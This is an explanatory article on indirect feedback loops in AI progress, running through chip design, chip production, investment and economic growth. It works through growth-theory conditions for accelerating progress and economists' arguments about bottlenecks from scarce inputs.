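# Indirect recursive improvement in AI: feedback through chips, investment and economic growth

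## What indirect improvement loops are

An indirect improvement loop is a process in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI) leads to further progress in AI without AI systems doing research on AI software. An AI system may help engineers design a faster chip that later AI systems run on. Or it may earn money that the company that owns it spends on a bigger data centre. Researchers usually discuss these loops alongside the better-known direct loop, in which AI systems improve the algorithms, data and training methods that produce the next AI systems. Both ideas go back to an argument best known in the version that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965.

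### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

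Good never settled whether a better machine meant one with cleverer programs on the same hardware, faster components, or more components. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) credited recent advances to improvements in computers and, above all, in programming. Yet the first task he set his imagined machine genius in that paper was to design "a far more economical and larger machine", which seems to be a hardware task. In 1965 he wrote that a machine could improve itself beyond recognition "by acquiring new equipment".

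He also expected that the achievements of people and computers working closely together would bring in large grants for further development by about 1980, which roughly describes a feedback loop through funding. Good (1959) had made a broader version of the argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicting that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines.

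In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) separated some of these possibilities by recasting the argument as a question about returns on reinvestment, which can go into more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. Good was also too sure of the result. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if the process runs short of some input that AI cannot supply.

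### What AI capability depends on

The capability of an AI system depends partly on its software, which here means training algorithms, data and the techniques engineers apply after the main training. It also depends on how much computing each chip can do and how many chips there are. Money improves capability only when someone spends it on chips, electricity or researchers.

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill set out the split into software, chip technology and chip production in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), published by Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of AI. They attach a feedback loop to each part, and acknowledge that the choice of three loops is "somewhat arbitrary" because each one divides into smaller ones.

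Researchers compare gains from these different sources using effective compute, which is computing power ("compute") multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Cunningham and colleagues measure software efficiency by the computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level, so efficiency doubles when that requirement halves. By their estimate, the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, one chip running 2026 methods does as much as 700 identical chips running 2019 methods.

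Effective compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the efficiency of the software. Suppose a company doubles the number of its chips, replaces them all with a type 1.5 times as fast, and halves the computing power that its software needs. Its effective compute is then 2 × 1.5 × 2, or six times what it was. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. They also report that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, which makes software about three times as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly tenfold a year, the same figure that Forethought uses for recent growth in effective compute. This is a rough estimate,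 because the figure for the stock of computing power covers far more chips than any one developer uses.

An AI system can therefore raise effective compute without improving AI software, by helping to make chips faster or more plentiful. Developers can use the increase to train a more capable model, run more copies of the one they have, or both.

### One pass through the direct loop

AI systems at a company suggest changes to a training method, write the code and run the experiments. The company trains its next model with the changes that worked. The new model is a better researcher, or it needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more copies of it. The new model then does the next round of research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* models the simplest version of this process, in which AI does all the research and the stock of chips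 never changes.

People are still involved in the actual process. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, while people were still clearly better at choosing what to work on. Anthropic also says the pace of chip-making or power grid expansion could turn out to be the limit on AI progress, though it thinks a stall is unlikely. If so, the loops that run through hardware and money matter much more.

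### The five indirect loops

In the chip technology loop, AI systems do research and design work for the companies behind AI chips, such as Nvidia, which designs them, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, whose machines print the circuits. This work yields a design or manufacturing process that gets more computing out of each chip. Factories use it to make new chips, data centres install them, and AI developers use them to train or run more capable AI, which chip companies then use to work on the next design. The number of factories can stay the same throughout. Forethought notes that some passes through the loop are quicker than others, because a factory can often start printing a new chip design at once, while an improvement to ASML's machines has to wait until someone builds the machines and installs them in a factory.

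The chip production loop increases the number of chips, even if the chips themselves don't improve. AI-controlled robots mine the raw materials and build and run chip factories. More factories produce more chips for training and running more AI. That AI designs better robots, which build still more factories. Forethought's central example is full automation, from the mine to the finished chip, but a partial version would also count, such as one where AI helps builders finish a factory sooner.

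The investment loop can run without AI doing any work on chips. An AI company sells the use of its models, or raises money from investors who expect large sales later, and spends the proceeds on computing power. It can then serve more customers and train a better model that is worth more to each of them, which gives it more money to spend on computing power. The article *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and can do the work of a human knowledge worker. Such a chip might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, and at those margins its owner would want as many chips as anyone could make.

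Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that loops of this kind already operate inside single AI companies. A single company can buy more chips without much effect on their price. But when the whole industry buys more, the price rises, and the money turns into computing power only as fast as factories can produce chips. The investment loop therefore depends on chip production, whether or not chip factories use robots.

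The general growth loop runs through the entire economy. AI takes over some ordinary work in offices, warehouses and building sites, so the economy produces more with the same number of people. Households and firms save part of the extra output and invest it. Some of that investment pays for chips, data centres and AI research, and the additional AI then takes over more work. Investment has always raised output, but in Davidson and colleagues' account it could now also add to the workforce. In an economy that runs on human labour, savings buy more machinery for the same workers, and each further machine adds less than the one before. When software on a chip can do some of the workers' tasks, buying more chips has some of the same effect as hiring more workers.

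Unlike the investment loop, the general growth loop works only if total output rises. The investment loop only needs an AI company's revenue to rise, which can happen when customers move their spending to AI from something else, even if total output hardly changes.

In the general research loop, AI makes researchers more productive in fields other than AI and chips. For example, AI might help chemists find a cheaper way to make solar panels. If manufacturers adopt it, electricity becomes cheaper, and many industries produce more from the same labour and equipment. The economy can then afford more of everything, including data centres and AI research, and the improved AI helps the chemists make further discoveries. 80,000 Hours describes something close to this as arguably a separate "productivity" loop, which adds to the effect of a growing population of AI workers. The general research loop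 has the longest route of the five, since a discovery has to spread through ordinary industry before any of the benefit reaches AI.

### Where the line runs

AI systems that do chip research belong with the indirect loops, even though they are doing research, because their results reach AI only through hardware. Once a better training method exists, a developer can use it on every machine it owns, but somebody has to manufacture each improved chip. The loop is direct when an AI system rewrites low-level code so that existing chips waste less of their capacity, because that gain is in software, but indirect when the same system redesigns the chip.

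Other authors classify these loops differently, so it is risky to apply a number from one paper to another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) group the links between all kinds of research into a single "technological feedback loop". They distinguish this from an "economic feedback loop", in which higher output pays for more research. Cunningham and colleagues use "direct" and "indirect" within the economic loops, according to whether the extra computing power goes into research on algorithms or into training.

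The loops also overlap. Revenue from the investment loop pays for chips that are faster because of the chip technology loop, so crediting the whole improvement to both loops counts it twice.

### Gain per pass and time lag

A loop's speed depends on its gain per pass and its time lag. The gain per pass is the improvement in AI that one trip round the loop adds, and the time lag is the time between one AI improvement and the next one it makes possible. The gain should include only improvements achieved in practice. A chip design that would double performance on paper adds nothing if no factory can make it. The mathematical model of AI research in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) similarly includes a term for the fraction of each potential gain that is realized.

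An example with invented numbers shows that a loop with a larger gain per pass can still produce slower growth if each pass takes longer. Suppose one pass through the direct loop raises effective compute by 10 percent and takes three months. Four passes fit into a year, each building on the last, so effective compute grows by about 46 percent a year (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). Suppose one pass through the chip production loop doubles effective compute but takes three years, which is equivalent to about 26 percent a year. After three years, the direct loop has multiplied effective compute by about 3.1 and the chip production loop has multiplied it by 2, even though the chip production loop's gain per pass is ten times as large.

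Either of two modest changes would reverse the order. If builders halved the time needed to put up chip factories, cutting the lag to 18 months, the chip production loop would give 59 percent a year. If instead the gain from each software pass dropped to 5 percent, the direct loop would give only 22 percent. The slower loop matters even while it stays slower, because software and hardware gains multiply. With the original numbers, the two loops running side by side would give about 84 percent a year.

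Actual lags differ at least as widely as the invented ones. Forethought estimates that training a new model takes months and building a chip factory takes years. Extra research effort can make up for a long lag only up to a limit. In Burtsev's model, when feedback is twice as strong as the drag from research problems getting harder, the effect of an improvement can double at most once per time lag, however much effort goes in. Once a loop reaches that limit, it can go faster at the same strength only if the lag gets shorter.

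### Speed-up, steady growth and acceleration

People use "acceleration" loosely for several patterns that have very different consequences. The mildest is a one-off speed-up. If AI helps to design a chip that is 30 percent faster, but the AI that runs on the new chip is no better at chip design than before, effective compute rises by 30 percent with no further gain. Even when each improvement does lead to another, the gains can shrink. If the first pass adds 10 percent, the next 5 and the next 2.5, and the gains keep halving, the total increase never exceeds about 21 percent.

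Growth is steadily exponential only if each pass through the loop adds the same percentage in the same time. The direct loop in the example does this. Its effective compute becomes enormous, but the growth rate stays constant, with a doubling about every 22 months for as long as the numbers in the example stay the same.

In true acceleration the growth rate rises, because the gain per pass grows or the lag shrinks. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the last, four doublings take about 33 months instead of 48. Which pattern a loop follows depends on whether each improvement leads to another at least as large, a condition formalized in growth theory. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it also continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers. A company that doubles its staff,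 for example, may well progress faster without any feedback loop.

For the same reason, a steep rise in AI capability is poor evidence of a loop. Burtsev shows that heavy spending and human effort can produce very fast progress while the feedback is still too weak to amplify it, and that a loop strong enough to amplify progress may at first look like ordinary growth. Researchers have to measure the gain over several successive cycles to distinguish a strong loop from ordinary growth, and a loop with a three-year lag completes only three cycles in a decade.

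## Growth theory: when the loops make progress accelerate

Economists had a theory of this kind of feedback long before language models existed. They were trying to explain why rich economies grow at a fairly steady rate even though the number of researchers keeps rising, and one common answer is that new ideas get harder to find. Davidson and colleagues extend that theory to an economy in which AI does some of the research and some of the ordinary work. In their model, growth accelerates if the combined feedback between technologies and through investment is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. The condition is easiest to understand by starting with a single technology and adding one complication at a time.

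### One technology that improves itself

The starting point is a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write its main equation as

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the level of a technology and L is the number of people doing research on it. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a technology that is already twice as good improves at half the rate with the same staff. The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more people join in. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiment to finish.

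Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, r, which is roughly how many times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's model, a technology can't keep growing at a steady rate unless the research workforce keeps growing. In the long run, the technology grows r times as fast as the workforce, so if r is one third and the workforce grows 3 percent a year, the technology improves 1 percent a year.

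Now suppose the technology does its own research, as AI software could. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. L then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

The simplest version, with λ equal to 1, shows why. If r is 2, each doubling of the software takes about 1.4 times as much research as the one before. But the number of AI researchers has also doubled, so the work takes about 0.7 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes eight and a half months and the one after that six months, and an infinite number of doublings fits into about three and a half years. Economists call that end date a singularity. No real technology becomes infinitely good, so in practice something the model leaves out has to slow progress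 before then.

If r is exactly 1, each doubling of the software needs twice as much research as the last and there are twice as many researchers to do it, so every doubling takes a year and growth is exponential. If r is a half, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last but there are only twice as many researchers, so the next doublings take two years, then four, then eight. The software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

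Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a model of this sort in 2017 to re-examine Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would certainly follow. As Davidson and colleagues describe it, a single parameter for the returns to scale determines whether the machine's growth fades or explodes. That parameter combines several forces, some of which have opposite effects, and the larger model separates them.

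### Two technologies that help each other

Better chips, like better software, increase the number of AI researchers by raising effective compute. Suppose AI does all the research on both technologies. One percent more AI researchers eventually makes software rS percent better and chips rH percent better, where rS and rH are the returns to research in each field. Together, these gains increase the number of AI researchers by rS + rH percent, and progress accelerates if the sum is above 1. If each technology has returns of 0.6, their sum is 1.2, so progress accelerates even though neither technology's returns would be enough alone.

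The strengths add up here because both technologies feed the same pool of workers. They multiply when one technology works only through another. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in chips eventually improves software by half a percent, a 1 percent improvement in software improves chips by 3 percent, and neither technology directly speeds up its own progress. A 1 percent improvement then becomes 1.5 percent after one trip round the loop, so progress accelerates despite the weak link from chips to software. Most real networks mix both patterns. For those, as Cunningham and colleagues explain, Davidson and his co-authors arrange the strengths of all the links in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which summarizes the combined strength of the feedback. Progress accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1.

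### Output reinvested as capital

Investment adds to the effect of a productivity gain on output. In the standard account of growth, an economy produces output with labour and capital, and 1 percent more capital raises output by α percent, where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If α is 0.4, a technology that makes everything 1 percent more productive raises output by 1 percent at first. Households and firms save part of the extra income, so the capital stock eventually grows by 1 percent too, which adds another 0.4 percent to output. Saving from that increase adds 0.16 percent, then 0.064 percent, and so on. The total is 1/(1−α) percent, or about 1.67 percent.

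Reinvestment therefore amplifies an improvement by two-thirds, but it cannot keep growth going without further improvements. Each round of reinvestment is smaller than the last because savings can't buy more workers.

The same amplification appears in a condition that Trammell and Korinek take from Aghion, Jones and Jones. In an economy with one technology, a fixed population and some capital used in research, growth is hyperbolic, heading for a singularity, if ξ/(1−α) is greater than β. Here ξ is the percentage by which research speeds up when the capital used in it rises by 1 percent. If α is 0.4, ξ has to be more than 0.6 times β, whereas without reinvestment it would have to be more than β.

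### Automation and the full condition

Automation removes the obstacle by replacing some of the labour with AI, which savings can buy. Davidson and his co-authors let AI do a fraction f of the tasks that people used to do in each sector. Following a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, they combine the tasks using a Cobb-Douglas function, which gives each task a fixed weight however much of it the economy does. One percent more AI workers then always raises a sector's labour input by f percent. This assumption is generous because it rules out shortages of the work that only people can do. The theory of bottlenecks covers those shortages.

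With four sectors, Davidson and colleagues find that growth is explosive if

fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

The letter after each f and r stands for the sector. Y is the production of ordinary goods and services, S is research on AI software, H is research on chips and other computing hardware, and A is research on all other technology. As before, r is the returns to research in that sector, and α is capital's share of income, so 1−α is labour's share.

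The terms come from tracing the effects of a 1 percent rise in the number of AI workers. Research effort on software rises by fS percent and software efficiency by fS·rS percent, and the same reasoning gives fH·rH for chips. General technology improves by fA·rA percent. Reinvestment multiplies the effect of this improvement on output by 1/(1−α), and spending on chips rises with output. In ordinary production, the extra AI workers raise output by (1−α)·fY percent, because labour contributes 1−α of the total. Reinvestment then multiplies this by 1/(1−α), leaving fY. The sum of the four terms is the further increase in AI workers that the original 1 percent makes possible. If it is more than 1 percent, the growth rate rises.

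Each term corresponds to one of the loops, and the last column shows how much the term adds to the sum if AI does all the tasks in its sector.

| Term | Loop | Contribution at full automation |
|---|---|---|
| fS·rS | direct loop | about 1 |
| fH·rH | chip technology loop | 5 |
| fY | general growth loop | 1 |
| fA·rA/(1−α) | general research loop | 0.53 |

The model has no separate terms for the chip production loop or the investment loop. It treats chips as invested output, so a chip factory run by robots counts as automated production, under fY. The model also has no separate AI company that could grow by winning customers from other firms.

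### The returns to research

The contributions in the table depend on estimates of r, and the most influential estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They compared the growth of various industries, products and firms with the research effort behind it. Everywhere they looked, effort was rising substantially while growth per researcher was falling sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling in the density of computer chips. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

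Chip research became much harder, but chips improved by far more than the difficulty grew, so the same history gives the chip technology loop a very high r. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of the research workforce. Over roughly the same four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times, assuming a doubling every two years. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of researchers, which is why Davidson and his co-authors set rH at 5.

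Research yields much smaller gains in the rest of the economy. The model's value for rA, also based on the work of Bloom and colleagues, is 0.32, so doubling research effort raises general productivity by only about 25 percent. Labour receives about 0.6 of income, and dividing 0.32 by 0.6 gives the 0.53 in the table.

For software, Davidson and colleagues rely on estimates that Anson Ho and co-authors published in 2024 of how quickly language models came to need less computing power for the same performance. This gives an rS of about 1, on the border between fading and accelerating progress. Cunningham and colleagues get the same value from a simpler calculation. They take software efficiency to have tripled each year, assume that research effort, meaning staff and computing power together, also tripled, and divide one growth rate by the other.

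### How much automation the condition requires

If AI takes over the same share f of tasks in all four sectors, the condition becomes f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53) > 1, so f has to exceed only about 13 percent. At that threshold, about two-thirds of the total comes from chip research and about 7 percent from general research.

Automating 20 percent of chip research could be enough to reach the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress (0.2 × 5 = 1), even if AI does nothing else in the economy. Software research alone would need about 100 percent automation, and ordinary production alone would need 100 percent. Research outside AI and chips can't reach the threshold by itself, because automating all of it contributes only 0.53.

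The result for ordinary production agrees with what Trammell and Korinek find by a different route. In their simplest case, machines can do all the work, including building more machines. Without technological progress, the number of machines then grows exponentially at a constant rate. If the machines also get better, growth accelerates; for example, their number might double in one year and triple in the next. In the Davidson condition, a sum of exactly 1 likewise gives constant exponential growth, and any further contribution makes growth accelerate.

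In a column about the paper, Davidson and colleagues say that automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. The condition for explosive growth gives a factor of five. Ten is close to the ratio between chip research and general research (5 divided by 0.53), so they may have mixed up the two comparisons.

If the chip estimate, rH, is lowered from 5 to 1, the contributions add up to 3.53 and the uniform threshold rises to about 28 percent. Automating chip research alone would then set off an acceleration only if the automation were complete, as with software. Changing the other estimates instead hardly affects the uniform threshold. Cutting rS to 0.5 moves it to 14 percent, and nearly doubling rA to 0.6 moves it to 12.5 percent. Whether modest automation across the economy could set off an acceleration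 therefore depends mostly on the chip estimate.

Growth would rise well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the economy's long-run growth rate. The loops then sum to only about 0.6, so each improvement leads to a smaller one and growth settles at a constant, higher rate. Automating another five percentage points of tasks would make growth unbounded.

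Trammell and Korinek describe a milder case, in which AI automates research but production still needs people. With returns of one third, long-run growth rises from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Before settling at that rate, the economy could grow fast for a while as large amounts of computing power went into research. They estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. A large one-off burst of research could matter a great deal even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself.

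### How soon a singularity would come

The condition determines whether growth explodes, but not when. Davidson and colleagues warn that growth may take many decades to explode in an economy only just above the threshold. To estimate dates for economies further above it, they run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With 15 percent of tasks automated in every sector, output reaches infinity after about 16 years. With 20 percent, it takes about 9 years. (The paper's main text swaps these two figures, but the figure caption has them right.) With software research fully automated and 5 percent of tasks automated everywhere else, it takes about 6 years.

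The six-year case has weaker feedback than the case with 20 percent automation everywhere. Its feedback terms sum to about 1.33 (1 for software plus 0.05 × 6.53 for the rest), compared with 1.51 for the uniform case. It probably arrives sooner because it relies on software, which already improves about threefold a year, while the uniform case relies mostly on chips. A weaker set of loops can take effect sooner if its parts move faster, much as in the earlier comparison of time lags.

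It is also fragile in a way that the 13 percent threshold is not. If rS were 0.5, the sum would fall to 0.83 and there would be no singularity. The break-even value of rS is about 0.67. Lowering rH to 1 would leave the sum at 1.13, so there would still be a singularity, though presumably much later.

Estimates of software progress are far too imprecise to show whether rS is above or below 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for training at small scale to tenfold a year for all the techniques that go into a model. If research effort tripled each year in every case, these would imply an rS from about 0.4 to 2.1. The true uncertainty may be smaller, since the estimates don't all measure the same thing, but an rS of 1 is a convenient value in the middle of a wide range.

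### Reasons to doubt the numbers

All the values of r describe research by people, and the calculation assumes they'll still apply when AI does the work. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why AI might do better. Human researchers have separate brains that exchange information slowly, while extra computing power can go into one larger, well-connected system, which could raise λ. A large model might also be able to work with combinations of ideas that no single person can hold in mind, which could lower β.

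Some of the apparent decline in research productivity may come from hiring weaker researchers, since the average ability of researchers seems to have fallen as research has expanded. An AI developer can avoid this by running more copies of its best model. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that, without this fall in average ability, the returns to research for the whole economy would be about 0.6, almost twice the usual figure.

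Doubts about the most important value, the returns to chip research (rH), favor a higher threshold instead. As Trammell and Korinek note, the data imply returns of about 5 only if chip research gained nothing from progress in other industries, which is hard to believe because chipmaking depends on advances in optics, chemistry and software. If outside discoveries produced part of the improvement, chip researchers produced less of it, and automating their work alone would have a smaller effect. An rH of 1 may well be too pessimistic, but the 28 percent threshold it gives is a fairer alternative to the 13 percent one than the thresholds produced by small adjustments to the other values.

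The historical record also gives only the ratio of λ to β, not their individual sizes, and this affects the dates more than the thresholds. In the one-technology model with an r of 2, if the first doubling takes a year, a λ of 1 and a β of 0.5 produce a singularity about three and a half years after the start. With a λ of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, the ratio is the same, but each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the last, and the singularity comes after about 15 years.

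In some economists' models, the growth rate has a ceiling because research depends so heavily on experiments that must be done one after another. Adding researchers, human or artificial, brings the economy closer to the ceiling without raising it. Trammell and Korinek point out that the ceiling might rise as technology improves, but that how it would rise is speculative.

The condition also leaves out companies' reasons for paying for research. A company that develops a better product profits from it only until someone else develops a better one. If AI makes improvements come faster, each brings in money for a shorter time, and companies may invest less in finding the next. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which partly automating research slows growth for this reason. This objection seems weaker for the chip and AI industries now, since companies are racing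 to spend more even though their products quickly go out of date. It could become stronger if the doublings came every few months.

The simulation also starts from an economy on balanced growth, where everything grows at a constant rate, but the AI industry is not in that state. The world's AI computing power has been growing more than threefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies has been growing two- to threefold a year. Neither can continue for long in an economy growing at a few percent a year. To the extent that recent progress depends on these temporary increases, a simulation that treats it as a steady state will predict the singularity too early.

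A related weakness is that estimating r by dividing the growth of a technology by the growth of research effort is accurate only when the technology grows at a roughly constant rate. Cunningham and colleagues think past software progress was smooth enough for this, but they don't expect it to stay smooth if a strong feedback loop takes hold. Research effort may already be growing faster than their estimate assumes. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If software progress didn't speed up to match, the true returns are lower than 1.

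The saving rate affects the dates but not the threshold, because any constant rate makes capital grow in step with output. What the savings buy also matters, because AI workers multiply through investment only if the money goes into computing power. Trammell and Korinek put US spending on information-processing equipment of all kinds at less than 2 percent of national output in 2024. That share could rise a lot, but an economy can't redirect a large part of its output to chips in a year or two. Davidson and colleagues include a slower variant of the model in an appendix, so the dates of 6, 9 and 16 years are at the fast end even of their own work.

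The thresholds deserve more weight than the dates because they depend on fewer assumptions, and the claim that chip research matters more than any other sector holds even if the estimated returns are much lower. Still, the 13 percent figure assumes that human work never becomes the scarce input, and that assumption probably affects the figure more than any other.

### A condition for a single company

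The four-sector condition treats the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues adapt the same theory to AI development and derive a condition with three channels. The first is the direct loop. In the second, AI brings in money that pays for training computation and data, which raise capability even if software does not improve. In the third, the money pays for research computation, which speeds up software improvement.

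In symbols, ε(X,Z) is the elasticity of X with respect to Z, the percentage by which X rises when Z rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates without outside help if these three lines add up to more than 1:

- direct loop: ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))
- money spent on training and data: ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)]
- money spent on research computation: ε(Y,C) × ε(C,A) × [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))

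C is the capability of AI and Y is output. A here means the efficiency of AI software (S in the Davidson condition), and Ȧ is its rate of improvement. T is training computation, D is data, E is computation for experiments and K is computation for running AI researchers. The divisor 1 − ε(Ȧ,A) has the same role as β in Jones's model, so research getting harder weakens both channels through software. The condition also assumes that spending on computing power and data rises one for one with output.

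If more capable AI brings in no extra money, ε(Y,C) is zero and only the direct loop remains. At the other extreme, the feedback through spending on training and data could exceed 1 on its own, and AI progress would then accelerate even if nobody found a better algorithm.

Cunningham and colleagues allow Y to mean either the output of a whole economy or the revenue of one company, and the difference is large. Their rough figures for the direct loop help show how large. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Each extra point takes about 15 percent more effective compute. With rS at 1, the direct loop can sustain itself only if each extra point also makes research about 15 percent more productive.

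Cunningham and his co-authors take the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold increase in productivity from using Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the measured benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The direct loop is therefore at roughly 0.6 of the required strength, and probably less, because Cunningham and his co-authors think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

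The economic channels would have to make up the other 0.4. If computing takes about two-thirds of research spending and data is left aside, each extra point would have to raise Y by about 4 percent. If Y is the output of the economy, 16 points should have raised it by more than 80 percent since February 2025, but it has not grown nearly that much. If Y is instead an AI company's revenue, an 80 percent rise over that period would be ordinary. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that such companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year.

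This suggests that the investment loop could be strong inside a company years before the general growth loop shows up in national output. It doesn't show that AI companies are already accelerating under their own power. Some of the growth in revenue came from customers who were slow to adopt existing models, and some from sales staff and new data centres that investors paid for. A better model may also win customers mainly because it is better than a competitor's, so an extra point could be worth much less to each company when they all improve together.

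Cunningham and colleagues omit both economic channels from their calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. They leave estimating the full condition to future work. This would require five more elasticities, including the response of output to AI capability, for which they find little direct evidence. Even good estimates of all five would not show how fast the loops run, because the condition does not include the delay between earning money and switching on the chips it buys.

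## Theory of bottlenecks: what happens when one input stays scarce

The 13 percent threshold assumes, implausibly, that more AI work can always make up for a shortage of something else, whether there are a thousand AI workers or a trillion. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) bases the main objection on William Baumol's "cost disease", the tendency for a growing share of spending to go to work that is hard to make more productive. It suggests that growth may depend more on what is essential and hard to improve than on what an economy does well.

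### Two tasks that need each other

How much a scarce input matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Suppose AI halves the cost of designing a product but not the cost of making it. If σ is 2, companies use four times as much design for each unit of manufacturing, so they spend more on design than before. If σ is 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much and spend less on it. Economists call inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The Cobb-Douglas function behind the 13 percent threshold has a σ of 1.

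Now take a company that spends half its money on design and half on manufacturing, with a σ of 0.5. Its output is 2/(1/D + 1/M), where D and M are the amounts of design and manufacturing it does. Both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI increases design tenfold, output rises to 1.82. If AI increases it a thousandfold, output rises to 1.998. Output can never more than double while manufacturing stays the same. With a σ of 1, the thousandfold increase would have multiplied output by about 32.

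If some tasks become free and nothing else changes, output can rise to at most (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level, where s is those tasks' original share of total costs.

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| one third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| half | 1.3 | 2 | 5 |
| 95 percent | 3.6 | 20 | about 1,100 |

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this formula to the US economy. Software accounts for about 2 percent of output, so infinitely productive software would make the country only 1 or 2 percent richer. They estimate that all the work someone could do remotely at a computer accounts for about a third of output. With their preferred σ of 0.3, making that work infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth.

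The second figure seems too low, because the calculation leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the gain would be nearly half. That is still a small gain from an unlimited supply of cognitive work.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks "weak links". They use official US accounts of output, capital, labour and income to estimate how much these tasks have held back growth. The accounts cover private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture over nearly the same period, and computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017.

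These accounts don't record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate when machines took them over. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and 4.2 percent in the computer industry.

They base σ on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They choose 0.3 because firms in those studies could also respond to prices by automating more tasks, which makes substitution look easier than it is within a fixed set of tasks. They also cite computers' share of private business income, which fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in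 the 1970s. When inputs are complements and one gets much cheaper, its share of income falls in this way. Jones (2026) makes a simpler version of the argument in *AI and Our Economic Future*, noting that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive.

According to Jones and Tonetti, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If businesses had never automated anything beyond the tasks machines did in 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more kinds of work, because the tasks that people still did soon limited the gains from better machines doing the same work.

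The weakest part of this is the history of automation that ChatGPT produced. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the key weak link in their results.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which new ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and some of those tasks help produce further ideas. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises slowly from 2 percent a year and stays below 3 percent until at least 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. The January draft put this gain at 19 percent, but either figure is small for 40 years of accelerating growth.

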